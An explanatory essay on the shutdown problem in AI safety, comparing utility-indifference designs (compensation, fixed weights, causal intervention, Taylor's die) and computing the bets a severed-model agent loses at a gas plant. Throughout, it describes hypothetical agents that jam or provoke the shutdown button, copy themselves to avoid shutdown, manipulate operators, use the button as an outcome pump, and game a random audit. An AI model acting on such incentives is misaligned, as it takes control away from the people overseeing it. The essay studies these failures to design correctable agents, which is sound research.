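# Agents that treat human choices as independent of the world, and the bets they lose

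## Shutdown buttons and why people press them

A shutdown button lets a human operator stop an artificial agent, an AI system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. To keep the agent from trying to influence the press, some proposed designs have it plan as if nothing in the world caused the press. But operators press for reasons, such as a danger they have noticed, so an agent that plans this way misjudges the correlation between presses and dangers. As a result, it accepts bets that lose on average and prepares for the wrong situations.

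For most existing software the shutdown problem does not come up. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which has no knowledge that people could switch it off and no means of stopping them. The trouble starts with an agent that understands its own off-switch and can do something about it, for instance by disabling the switch or copying itself to another server. Such an agent needs no instinct for survival. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia article on the subject, describes an agent built to make paperclips: it resists being switched off simply because it predicts fewer paperclips afterwards. Writing a shutdown routine into its code does not help for long if the agent can edit that code, since the routine also lowers the expected number of paperclips. Designers have therefore concentrated on the goal itself, looking for one under which the agent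 has no reason to interfere. (Talk of what an agent "wants" is shorthand here, as in Thornley, for how it acts.)

### The three-step model

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard formal treatment of the shutdown button. The title refers to the wider property of tolerating or assisting correction by one's makers. In the paper's model, the agent takes a first action, observes whether the programmers press the button, and then takes a second action, which may be to shut down. For each first action, the agent has a probability for each thing it might observe, so it can work out in advance how a first action would change the chance of a press.

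The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of events. It picks the actions with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. It works backwards, finding the best second action for each observation and then choosing the best first action given those later choices.

The design uses two utility functions. Normal utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want from the agent. They may have got it wrong, which is a large part of why there is a shutdown button. Shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues assume the programmers already have a satisfactory U_S, but concede this is unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately gave up control of its heavy machinery, but dismantling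 the work first could keep parts of the agent running for days.

The task is to combine U_N and U_S into one function that the agent can maximise throughout. Soares and colleagues want the agent to shut down when the button is pressed, to have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, to ensure that any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise to maximise U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is. This satisfies the first demand but generally fails the next two. As an illustration, suppose undisturbed work is worth 10 units, the chance of a press is 0.1, and a proper shutdown is worth c units. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1c, or 9 + 0.1c. Jamming the button lowers normal utility by half a unit but guarantees 9.5, which is better whenever c is below 5. Provoking the operators also lowers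 normal utility by half a unit, but raises the chance of a press to 0.5. The expected utility is then 0.5 × 9.5 + 0.5c, which is better than leaving the button alone once c exceeds about 10.6.

Soares and colleagues prove both cases in general. An agent will take an action it would otherwise avoid if the action makes a press less likely and the agent places a low enough value on shutdown, or if the action makes a press more likely and that value is high enough. The second case may be more dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button could deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press it.

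When c is between 5 and 10.6, the agent in the example leaves the button alone, but only because interfering carries a penalty. As the penalty shrinks, the two thresholds converge on 10, the value of undisturbed work. With no penalty, any other value of c gives the agent a reason to interfere. Setting c to 10 in advance wouldn't keep the agent indifferent either, because its prospects can change. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. Normal operation is now worth far more to it than shutdown, so it again has an incentive to prevent a press, whereas a loss would give it an incentive to cause one.

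Soares and colleagues think that simply adding a penalty for tampering is the wrong approach, because the agent would still gain from influencing its programmers and so would search for ways to do it that the penalty's definition of tampering doesn't cover. They would prefer an agent that doesn't search for such ways at all.

The difficulty doesn't depend on the details of their model either. Thornley considers a broader class of agents, which need not maximise expected utility, and lets them leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Under conditions that each look innocuous, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press when it gives up nothing by doing so, and an agent that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one. Having no preference is rare. Thornley describes an agent whose job is to discover facts, with short and long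 histories in which it finds anywhere from zero to five. If it prefers more facts to fewer among histories of the same length, and can compare any two histories, then it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairings of a short history with a long one. Thornley also proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to manipulate the button later.

This is why designers want an indifferent agent, one that will not give up any normal utility to change the probability of a press. Several formulas aim at this, some by changing how the agent reasons about what causes a press. Soares and colleagues stress that the button is a toy model for studying correction in general, and that they do not expect anyone to attach one to a real agent. People who correct a machine in other ways also tend to do so because of something they have seen.

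### Seeing a press and supposing one

The three-step model includes the probability of a press but not its causes. The simplest way to add them is a chain in which a hazard leads the operator to form an intention to press, and the intention leads to a press. A hazard here is any dangerous condition that makes a press more likely, such as a gas leak in a plant that the agent runs. The operator smells gas, decides to stop the machinery and pushes the button. Both links are imperfect, since an operator can miss a leak or respond to a false alarm, and a button can jam.

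An agent that plans around hazards and button presses needs their joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination: a leak with a press, a leak without a press, a press without a leak, and neither. The separate probabilities of a leak and a press determine these four probabilities only if the two events are independent, meaning that learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities.

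An agent can reason in two ways from the supposition that the button is pressed. Conditioning treats the press as having come about in the usual way, so the agent revises its beliefs about the causes and infers that there is probably a leak. Intervention treats the press as set from outside, by a process that bypasses the usual causes, so the agent has no reason to revise its beliefs about leaks. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this second supposition as do(B), where B is the press. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that an intervention on a variable in a causal diagram breaks the arrows that point into it and leaves all the others in place. Under do(B), the agent therefore still receives the signal and shuts down, but it can't infer anything about the operator or the leak from the press.

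In an example from Jeffrey (1969), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* repeats, a fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and soon afterwards brings a storm. Seeing the mercury drop is therefore a reason to expect a storm, but someone who forces it down by hand learns nothing about the weather.

The gap between the two suppositions can be large. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which makes her likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. Given the example's probabilities, her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on other days. If an intervention settles whether she eats one, the chance is 0.26 either way.

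Many philosophers hold that Cheryl, deciding about her own breakfast, should use the 0.26, because her choice does not cause the migraine. That advice concerns a person's own choice. A press of the shutdown button is somebody else's choice, which the agent only observes, and like a barometer reading it can be evidence about the world. Reasoning by do(B) is accurate if the press comes from outside the usual causal chain, for example from a timer in a scheduled test, but not if the operator pressed because of the gas.

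### A numerical example

The following invented figures illustrate the size of the error. A hazard (H) is present with probability P(H) = 0.10. The operator presses the button (B) with probability P(B | H) = 0.90 if there is a hazard and P(B | no H) = 0.02 if there is none, where the bar means "given". The operator's intention has no row of its own because these conditional probabilities already cover both links of the chain.

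In the true joint distribution, a hazard with a press has probability 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and a press with no hazard has probability 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018. The other two probabilities follow by subtraction.

| True distribution | Press | No press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| No hazard | 0.018 | 0.882 | 0.900 |
| Total | 0.108 | 0.892 | 1.000 |

The probability of a press is the sum of its column, P(B) = 0.108. Conditioning on a press means keeping only that column, which gives P(H | B) = 0.09 / 0.108, or about 0.833. Conditioning on the absence of a press gives P(H | no B) = 0.01 / 0.892, or about 0.011. For this operator, a press therefore raises the probability of a hazard from one in ten to five in six, and the absence of a press lowers it to about one in ninety.

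Now suppose the agent plans with the press set by intervention. Arbital describes this step as severing the press from its causal parents, the variables with arrows pointing into it. The probability of a hazard is then 0.10 under both do(B) and do(no B). To combine the two cases into one distribution, the agent needs a weight for each. Designs differ in the weights they use, and poor weights would introduce a separate error, so the agent in this example uses the correct ones, 0.108 for a press and 0.892 for no press. Each cell of the severed model is then the product of its row and column totals.

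| Severed model | Press | No press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.0108 | 0.0892 | 0.1000 |
| No hazard | 0.0972 | 0.8028 | 0.9000 |
| Total | 0.1080 | 0.8920 | 1.0000 |

Over a thousand days, the true figures give about 108 presses, 90 of them on days with a hazard. The severed model also gives 108 presses, but only about 11 fall on days with a hazard. It therefore predicts about 89 hazard days without a press instead of 10, and 97 false alarms instead of 18. The Alignment Forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* attributes the faults of a similar design to the agent's "weird beliefs about the joint distribution" of the press and the behaviour of the people around it.

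The severed model assigns 0.0792 too little probability to each of the two cells in which press and hazard agree, and 0.0792 too much to each of the two in which they disagree. These errors cancel along every row and column, so the model still gives the correct overall probability of a hazard and of a press. An inspector who checked the agent's forecast of hazards or its forecast of presses separately against the plant's records would find it accurate. The error would show up only if the inspector looked at the two records side by side.

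## How indifference designs cut the choice off from its causes

Designers arrived at the severed model while repairing earlier designs, which kept the link between presses and hazards but gave the agent a reason to exploit it. To see what they changed, consider how an agent values an action a that it must choose before it knows whether there will be a press. With the plain combination of U_N and U_S, the value is

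P(no B | a) × E[U_N | a, no B] + P(B | a) × E[U_S | a, B]

where E means expected value. An agent can raise this total without doing its work any better. It can make a press more or less likely, or it can rearrange which situations come with a press and which come without one. Severing removes both opportunities by changing the value to

(1 − w) × E[U_N | a, do(no B)] + w × E[U_S | a, do(B)]

where the weight w is the same for every action. Because no action can change w, the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. And because do() treats the press as coming from outside, the agent gains nothing by linking it to other events. The earlier designs also held the weight constant, but they went on conditioning on the press.

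### Compensation for a press

The oldest of these designs makes up for any utility the agent loses when a person presses the button. Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. A capable system would respond by targeting the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes letting a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, set off the explosives, and changing the system's utility function so that the system has no preference about how X turns out.

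In each group of possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment of X, let E1 be the worlds where X sets off the explosives and E0 the worlds where it doesn't. Let U(E1) and U(E0) be the agent's expected utilities in them. The change replaces the utility u of each world in E1 with u − U(E1) + U(E0) and leaves all other worlds as they were. For example, if the agent expects 10 units of utility without an explosion and 2 with one, every explosion world gains 8 units, which makes the two expectations equal.

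Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement partly because its probability stays constant. He also proves that the correction works for several histories at once, so an agent can use it before knowing which history it is in. That proof relies on X being independent of everything before it, so that each history makes up the same share of the worlds in E1 as in E0. An operator's press doesn't meet this condition. In the plant from the numerical example, histories with a hazard make up 83% of the worlds with a press and only 1% of the worlds without one.

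Soares and colleagues apply the same idea to an operator's button in their three-step model. Without a press, the agent's utility is U_N. With a press, it is U_S + f(a), where a is the agent's first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | a, no B] − E[U_S | a, B]

The positive term is a bonus equal to what the agent would have expected without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. The negative term subtracts what the agent expects from shutting down, so the agent has no reason to cause a press either. Adding f(a) to the expected value of U_S after a press leaves E[U_N | a, no B], which is also what the agent expects without a press. The action is therefore worth E[U_N | a, no B], however likely a press is.

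In the earlier example, undisturbed work was worth 10 units, and jamming the button or provoking the operators lowered that by half a unit. The compensated agent values leaving the button alone at 10 and each kind of interference at 9.5, whatever value the designers put on a proper shutdown. It also obeys the button. Since f(a) doesn't depend on the second action, an agent that sees a press picks that action by U_S alone.

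The formula also makes the agent choose its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed there would be no press, as Soares and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5. Because the agent conditions on the absence of a press, it still takes account of the link between presses and hazards. In the plant, a leak occurs on about one in ninety days without a press, so the agent prepares for leaks as if they were nine times rarer than they are.

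Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this behaviour effective disbelief and illustrate it with a coin. An agent that is certain of tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that is unsure about the coin but receives the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because no bet can affect what it gets in that case. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the two kinds of agent behave identically as long as they can't influence the event. But an agent may well be able to influence whether a shutdown button is pressed, and a fixed reward for a press would then give it a reason to cause or prevent one. Compensation avoids this by letting the reward for a press rise and fall with the agent's prospects.

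A reader's comment on Raemon's *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important* (2025) gives an everyday example. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London, where he will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 to make up for the longer walk. Bob never loses money when she presses the button, so he has no reason to interfere with it.

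He has no reason to prepare for a press either. Suppose a route that passes close to both landmarks would take him one minute longer. His compensation depends on where he is when Alice presses, so the detour would cost him £1 whether she presses or not. Bob therefore takes the fastest way to the bridge, just as he would if Alice had no button.

This lack of preparation is a serious fault in an agent with more at stake than a walk. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could make the machinery stop safely after a press, but it won't give up any U_N to do so, however little. Suppose leaving out the stopping routine gains 1 unit under U_N and loses 1,000 under U_S. The bonus in f(a) then rises by 1 and the penalty shrinks by 1,000, so the agent's compensation rises by 1,001. After a press, this more than covers the 1,000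 units of U_S it has lost, and the agent counts itself 1 unit better off.

Arbital traces this to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility. An agent that keeps recalculating its compensation may also disagree with its later self about what to do, because the two use different values. Building the later values into the utility function from the start removes the disagreement, but the agent then receives compensation for any damage to its prospects under U_S.

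### Managing the news

An agent that can't gain from changing how often presses happen may still gain from changing when they happen. To show this, Soares and colleagues add a coin toss to what the agent observes. Heads is worth 10 under U_N and tails is worth nothing. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects a value of 5.

Alternatively, the agent can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | arm, no B] is 10. Compensation raises the value of the worlds with a press to 10 as well, so the agent values building the arm at 10, twice as much as watching. The coin still lands tails half the time. The arm only ensures that the button is pressed when it does, and the agent then receives the average value of the worlds without a press.

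Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. They take the phrase from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it to criticise evidential decision theory, the view that one should choose the action that would be the best news. The agent would still have this incentive if the chance of heads were one in a million, because an arm that pressed the button in every other case would still raise the agent's valuation to 10. The agent could therefore take wild gambles and arrange to have itself shut down whenever they failed.

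Even without an arm to press the button, the agent could commit itself to destructive behaviour after every disappointment, so that its operators would press it. The agent also has an incentive to prevent presses after good news, since each one takes a good outcome out of the worlds that set its valuation. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent whose operators tend to shut it down after what it considers very good news would have a reason to modify the operators.

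The problem comes from using the same payment in different situations. In the coin example, f(a) depends on whether the agent built the arm but not on how the coin landed, so a press pays the same after tails as after heads. In the comment about Alice and Bob, the device avoids this by calculating Bob's payment from his position and the traffic at the moment of the press. If he is stuck in a crowd and the bridge is now 50 minutes away, a press pays him only what the slow walk would have earned.

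This works as long as the device has all the information that matters to Bob's journey. If Alice presses because she has heard that the bridge is closed, and the device hasn't received that news, it pays Bob for a walk he could not have completed. Calculating the payment without considering why Alice pressed is safe only if her reason doesn't depend on information the device lacks. An operator who smells gas is in the same position as Alice.

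### Fixed weights

Another way to stop an agent from steering towards or away from a press is to fix the weights directly. In Arbital's version, the agent values an action at

0.75 × E[U_N | a, no B] + 0.25 × E[U_S | a, B]

as though the probability of a press were 0.25 whatever it did. Unlike compensation, this gives shutdown utility some influence before a press. In the building-site example, leaving out the stopping routine would gain 0.75 units and lose 250, so the agent would write the routine.

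The expectations, however, still condition on whether the button is pressed. Arbital considers an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if the asteroid hits and leaving it alone otherwise. The asteroid then misses in every world where the button is not pressed. If a miss is worth 100 units under U_N and a hit is worth nothing, the commitment raises the U_N part of the valuation from 0.75 to 75. The commitment does not affect the asteroid, but the agent behaves as if it had reduced the chance of a hit from 99% to 25%.

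Arbital calls a button used this way an outcome pump. The agent could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

Fixed weights can also make the agent misjudge a hazard, even if it isn't scheming. In the plant, the chance of a leak is about 0.011 without a press and 0.833 with one. Weighting these by 0.75 and 0.25 gives an overall chance of about 0.22, more than twice the true figure of 0.10. Correct weights would fix this error, but they wouldn't stop the agent from changing what is correlated with a press.

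### Intervening on the press

Soares and colleagues suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might remove the incentive to manage the news. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a design of this kind, which Arbital describes under the name "stable actions". They wanted the agent to treat the probability of a press as a fixed value, w, that turns out to be correct. The agent's action may affect that probability, so an action is called stable if it is the best choice when w equals the probability of a press given that action.

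Under this rule, an agent that conditions on the press can still use the button as an outcome pump, and in Arbital's asteroid case it may have no stable action. Olah and Taylor's actual proposal therefore intervenes on the press, using do(B) and do(no B), instead of conditioning on it. This gives the severed formula from the start of this section, with w set to the self-consistent probability.

The coin example shows what the intervention changes. The arm adds a causal path from the coin to the button. The coin also affects U_N directly, since only heads is worth anything. When the agent conditions on no press, it reasons backwards that the arm didn't move, so the coin must have landed heads. This inference raised the value of building the arm from 5 to 10.

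Under do(no B), something other than the arm holds the button up, so the agent can't learn anything about the arm or the coin from the button's position. The chance of heads remains one half, and building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. Any cost of building it now deters the agent. The asteroid scheme fails in the same way, because the chance of a hit under do(no B) stays at 99% whatever the agent has committed to.

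The same step also cuts the path that runs from a gas leak through the operator to the button, because it removes every arrow into the button, whether the agent created the connection or it exists because the operator is doing the job properly.

Cutting only the connections that the agent builds would not be enough. The agent that misbehaves after every disappointment to provoke a press builds no connection to the button. It relies on the operators' ordinary readiness to stop a machine that is doing harm. A formula that left this existing connection intact would also preserve the agent's incentive to misbehave.

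With the plant's figures, the designs compare as follows.

| How the agent plans | Weight on a press | Chance of a hazard without a press | Chance of a hazard with a press | Overall chance of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.108 | 0.011 | 0.833 | 0.100 |
| Compensation | 0 | 0.011 | not used | 0.011 |
| Fixed weights | 0.250 | 0.011 | 0.833 | 0.217 |
| Severing with correct weights | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

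Compensation and fixed weights get the overall chance of a hazard wrong but keep the true chances within each case. Severing keeps the true overall chance but gets the chances within each case wrong. An inspector who looked only at preparations for leaks could therefore catch a compensated agent but not a severed one.

The cut falls between the operator's action and the button, so the agent can still learn some things from the operator. If it sees the operator sniff the air and run across the room, it can infer a leak. But it can't connect the operator's behaviour, or the leak, with whether the button ends up pressed.

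Severing also largely fixes the agent's failure to prepare for shutdown. If the agent gives a press a weight of 0.108, leaving out the stopping routine on the building site gains it about 0.9 units and loses it 108. Researchers took the design seriously partly because it removes the agent's motive to interfere with the button and gives it a reason to keep its machinery stoppable. According to Arbital, however, the agent might misbehave because it can no longer take account of the correct correlation between the button and other events. It might then give the actual world a very low probability, or none.

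A formula can contain do() and still leave the agent a reason to manage the news. One early attempt to write the causal idea as a single utility function used these two cases:

- without a press, U_N + E[U_S | a, do(B)]
- with a press, U_S + E[U_N | a, do(no B)]

Each case adds the expected value of the other goal under an intervention. In the coin example, suppose that the value of shutting down doesn't depend on how the coin lands, so the U_S terms add the same amount to every option. Leaving those terms out, watching the coin is worth 5. With the arm, heads leaves the button unpressed and gives 10. Tails leads to a press, and the agent then receives E[U_N | arm, do(no B)], which is 5 because the intervention leaves the coin at even odds. The arm is therefore worth 7.5 on average, so the agent would build it if doing so used up less than 2.5 units of value.

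The formula treats the press as independent of its causes when calculating the payment, but the real button still determines which case applies, and the arm has tied that button to the coin. The agent therefore still gains something when the coin lands tails, though less than under the original compensation formula. The gain disappears if the payment reflects how the coin actually landed. A press after tails then brings nothing from U_N, the average is 5, and using the arm is no better than watching. The gain also disappears in Olah and Taylor's version, where the real button does not affect the valuation before a press.

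### A die that overrides the button

Taylor also described a device that produces the effect of do() with an ordinary chance event. A hidden three-sided die determines how the button behaves. With a very small probability ε, a mechanism blocks the button so that nobody can press it, and with the same probability, a mechanism pushes it down. Otherwise the button works as usual. The agent can see whether the button is down but not how the die landed.

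The agent's utility is then

- (1 − w) × U_N if the mechanism blocks the button
- w × U_S if the mechanism pushes it down
- zero if the button works normally

Only the two rare cases matter to the agent. In both, the die determines the button's position, so the agent has no reason to push the button, guard it or talk to the operator about it. Because ε multiplies the value of every action equally, the agent makes the same choices whether the chance of an override is one in a million or one in a hundred.

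The agent still obeys the button on ordinary days. Once it sees that the button is down, it knows that the mechanism did not block it, so only the case with U_S still counts. If the button stays up, only the case with U_N still counts. The agent pursues the right goal either way, although it may know that the die almost certainly did nothing.

Before the agent sees whether the button has been pressed, it maximises a weighted average of the two goals. With w at one half, it plans as if each goal were equally likely. It gathers resources useful for either goal and puts off important decisions until it can see the button. With w close to zero, it plans almost entirely for U_N and so resembles the compensated agent, except that do(no B) keeps the chance of a leak at 0.10. Setting w to the actual probability of a press gives Olah and Taylor's rule.

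The die also removes the link between presses and hazards. It lands without regard to leaks, so there is a leak on one in ten of the days when it blocks the button and on one in ten of the days when it pushes the button down. Leaks and presses are therefore independent on the days that count. Days when an operator smells gas and presses a working button all belong to the case worth zero. Taylor pointed out that such an agent would accept bad bets about the operator's behaviour and would want to prevent people from using other means to stop it after the button failed.

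Armstrong and O'Rourke define this type of design in general terms and call it a causal counterfactual. It replaces the press and its absence with two substitute events, each of which must guarantee the real event it stands for. The agent must be unable to influence either substitute, and at least one must still be possible at every point in the agent's history. Each must also be statistically independent of the reward that goes with it. Taylor's die meets these conditions, with the forced press standing for a press and the blocked button for its absence.

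In one example, a robot at a concert venue is supposed to give wristbands to customers over 18, and later serves drinks at the bar. At the bar it gains 1 unit for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Half the customers are adults, and the robot can judge age correctly from appearance two times in three. A human checks a random 1% of customers and penalises the robot for mistakes. The robot earns about 0.50 units per customer if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone.

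The causal counterfactual counts the bar reward only for customers whom the human checks, and bases it on their real age. The robot can't influence who gets checked or how old anyone is, so handing out extra wristbands no longer increases its reward. It therefore serves the people it believes to be adults. Because the human picks customers at random, the checked customers are representative of the rest.

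When the method is applied to a shutdown button, the die again picks days at random, and those days have the usual share of leaks. But on those days the operator's decision does not determine whether the button is pressed. The wristband case did not need that link, but here a rule about presses that holds on the chosen days can fail on all the others.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a policy counterfactual, in which the reward depends on what would have happened had the agent followed some default policy. For a shutdown button, the reward could depend on whether the operator would have pressed it if the agent had worked in a standard way. That hypothetical press would still depend on leaks, and the agent couldn't change it. But as they note, the approach doesn't give people actual control over an agent, because the agent responds to the hypothetical press rather than the real one.

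The causal counterfactual responds to the real button, but its independence condition rules out using the operator's own presses as the substitute event when a hazard affects both the press and the value of shutting down. Suppose a gas leak makes the operator press the button regardless of what the agent does, and also makes an abrupt shutdown more dangerous. The agent can't influence this press, and the press guarantees that the button is down, but it fails the condition because it is correlated with U_S. A forced press on a randomly chosen day would satisfy the definition.

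## Bets that an agent with a severed model gets wrong

An agent that plans around forced presses can lose money on ordinary days, when the operator controls the button. Taylor raised this objection to the die design in May 2016, in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. The agent cares only about the days when the die overrides the button, so it acts as if a press had nothing to do with whether the operator intended one, or even with whether the operator pushed the button. It will therefore accept bets that make sense only on that assumption, and anyone who knows how presses and hazards are actually related can profit by offering them.

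Suppose the button in the plant from the numerical example almost never jams or moves by itself. Over a thousand days, the operator pushes it on about 108, and it goes down on the same 108. The severed model multiplies the probability of a push by the probability that the button goes down. It therefore predicts that the operator will push and the button will go down on only about 12 days, and that the operator will push and the button will stay up on about 96. The agent would pay up to 9.6 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the operator pushes and the button stays up. A neighbour could sell it one every morning, collect £96 over the thousand days and pay out almost nothing.

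Soares and colleagues briefly made an earlier version of the objection in their 2015 paper, saying that Armstrong's form of indifference makes agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs and so "take bad gambles". They give no example, but one is easy to construct. In Armstrong's version, a button press takes effect unless a rare chance event blocks it, and the agent plans as if the block will happen. Even if the event blocks only one press in a million, the agent will stake all its money, at even odds, on the next press having no effect. A comment on *Double indifference is better indifference*, a post about refining Armstrong's method, says more generally that the agent accepts bets "at any odds" against ever switching to its second utility function.

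A more recent design drew the same complaint. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* builds an agent from two parts, one planning under do(no B) and the other under do(B). A commenter pointed out that this agent could lose money to another agent that sees the correlation between the button and the person pressing it. Someone replied that this was true but not fatal, since a correctable agent will probably be inefficient in some ways. They added that it would be better to avoid this inefficiency, and that they knew of no argument that it was necessary.

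### Three kinds of bet

How much the agent loses depends on what the bet is about. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. For a trader who cares only about the average result, the ticket's fair price in pounds is the probability of the event, so the trader buys below that price and sells above it.

Assume for now that U_N and U_S value money equally, so that a pound is worth the same to the agent with or without a press. Assume also that the bet doesn't change how anyone at the plant behaves. The severed agent then values a ticket at

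(1 − w) × P(ticket pays | do(no B)) + w × P(ticket pays | do(B))

where w is the weight on a press.

A ticket that pays whenever the operator presses the button never pays under do(no B) and always pays under do(B), so the agent values it at w, its weight on do(B). With the correct weight of 0.108, the agent values the ticket correctly. With Arbital's fixed weight of 0.25, it would pay up to 25 pence for a ticket worth 10.8 pence. With a weight of zero, it would sell the ticket for any price, however low.

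Designers don't always choose the weight to match how often people press. *Human Control* (2023) considers a rule called causal indifference, which adds the expected normal utility under do(no B) to a positive constant β times the expected shutdown utility under do(B). The weight on a press is then β/(1 + β). If β is 1, the agent treats a press as 50% likely. To match the operator in the example, β would have to be about 0.12. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, the weight comes from negotiation between the agent's two parts. According to a comment there, the agent's probability of a press then mostly reflects the parts' bargaining power, and the proposal would give most of that power to the part that pursues U_N. If the resulting weight were 0.01, the agent would sell the 10.8-pence ticket for little more than a penny.

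**Called-off bets.** In a called-off bet, the seller refunds the price unless a stated condition occurs. Fusco (2024) refers to these as "De Finetti-style conditional bets", after the statistician Bruno de Finetti, and represents the refund as a special outcome in a formal model of decisions. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if there is a hazard, and the seller refunds its price, q, if there is no press. Nobody gains or loses on a day without a press, so the buyer's average gain is

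P(B) × [P(H | B) − q]

This is zero when q equals P(H | B), so the fair price is 0.833. The severed agent instead calculates w × [P(H | do(B)) − q], which is zero when q is 0.10. The weight w affects how much the bet matters to the agent but not the price at which it changes sides, so correcting the weight doesn't correct the price.

A neighbour who buys one of these tickets every day for 10 pence gets a refund on 892 days out of a thousand. On the other 108 days, the agent keeps £10.80 in total and pays out £90, a net loss of £79.20.

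A ticket on hazard and press together pays £1 only if both events happen, and the seller keeps the price in every case. Its fair price is £0.09, but the severed agent values it at £0.0108. If the agent sells a thousand tickets at its own price, one a day, it takes in £10.80 and pays out £90 on average, again losing £79.20.

Each of these mispriced bets has a counterpart on days without a press, where the agent makes the opposite mistake and pays too much.

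| What the £1 ticket covers | Fair price (£) | Severed agent's price (£) | What the agent does | Average loss per ticket (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.108 | 0.108 | Prices it correctly | 0 |
| Hazard | 0.100 | 0.100 | Prices it correctly | 0 |
| Hazard, with a refund if there is no press | 0.833 | 0.100 | Sells too cheaply | 0.0792 |
| Hazard, with a refund if there is a press | 0.011 | 0.100 | Pays too much | 0.0792 |
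| Hazard and press | 0.090 | 0.0108 | Sells too cheaply | 0.0792 |
| Hazard without a press | 0.010 | 0.0892 | Pays too much | 0.0792 |

The losses in the last column assume the correct weight of 0.108 and a trade at the agent's own price. They are averages, and the agent wins some of these bets on some days. They don't show whether a neighbour could combine the bets into a guaranteed loss for the agent.

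The error doubles for a ticket that pays whenever the operator makes the right decision, which means pressing the button during a hazard and leaving it alone otherwise. The operator is right on about 97% of days. The severed model gives 81%, the rate for an operator who presses on 108 randomly chosen days in a thousand. The agent would therefore sell this ticket for about 16 pence too little.

The agent wouldn't learn better prices from losing money. It could keep perfect records of 90 hazards in 108 presses and still lose, because do(B) removes the link between hazard and press however strong the evidence for it. Being wary of eager buyers wouldn't help either, because the neighbour has no information that the agent lacks. Under Taylor's die, the price doesn't change after the agent sees the button go down, because only a forced press counts. The agent would raise its price only if it had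 other evidence of gas, such as a sensor reading.

### How the loss depends on the operator

The figure of 0.0792 comes from a general formula. Suppose the agent uses the correct weight, so that w = P(B), and sells a £1 ticket on hazard and press at its own price. On average it pays out P(H and B) and receives P(H)P(B), which makes its expected loss

P(H and B) − P(H)P(B)

This quantity is the covariance of the two events, where each event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. It measures how much more often the events occur together than they would if they were independent. Here it is 0.09 − 0.0108, or 0.0792.

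With any other weight, the agent charges wP(H), and the expected loss has two parts:

[P(H and B) − P(H)P(B)] + P(H) × [P(B) − w]

The first part comes from severing and the second from the wrong weight, and the two can partly cancel. A weight of 0.25 lowers the loss on this ticket to 0.065, and a weight of 0.9 would remove it. But an agent with that weight would also pay 90 pence for the ticket on a press alone, which is worth 10.8 pence, so no single weight gives the right price for both tickets.

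The covariance can also be written in terms of what the operator does. The probability of hazard and press together is P(H)P(B | H), so the covariance equals P(H) × [P(B | H) − P(B)]. The overall chance of a press, P(B), is an average of the chances with and without a hazard. Substituting that average gives

P(H) × P(no H) × [P(B | H) − P(B | no H)]

The bracket shows how much more likely the operator is to press when there is a hazard than when there isn't. If hazards occur on one day in ten, the agent would lose the following amounts with different operators.

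| Operator | Chance of a press with a hazard | Chance of a press without one | Average loss per £1 ticket (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at random | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0 |
| Misses half the hazards | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.0432 |
| Operator in the example | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.0792 |
| Never makes a mistake | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0900 |

If the operator presses at random, hazard and press are independent, so the severed model is accurate and the agent loses nothing. The loss grows as the operator becomes more attentive. A company that trained its operators better or gave them gas detectors would therefore increase the agent's losses, even though the plant would be safer. If leaks tended to overcome operators before they could reach the button, presses would be rarer during hazards and the covariance would be negative. The agent would then overvalue the ticket on hazard and press and lose by buying it.

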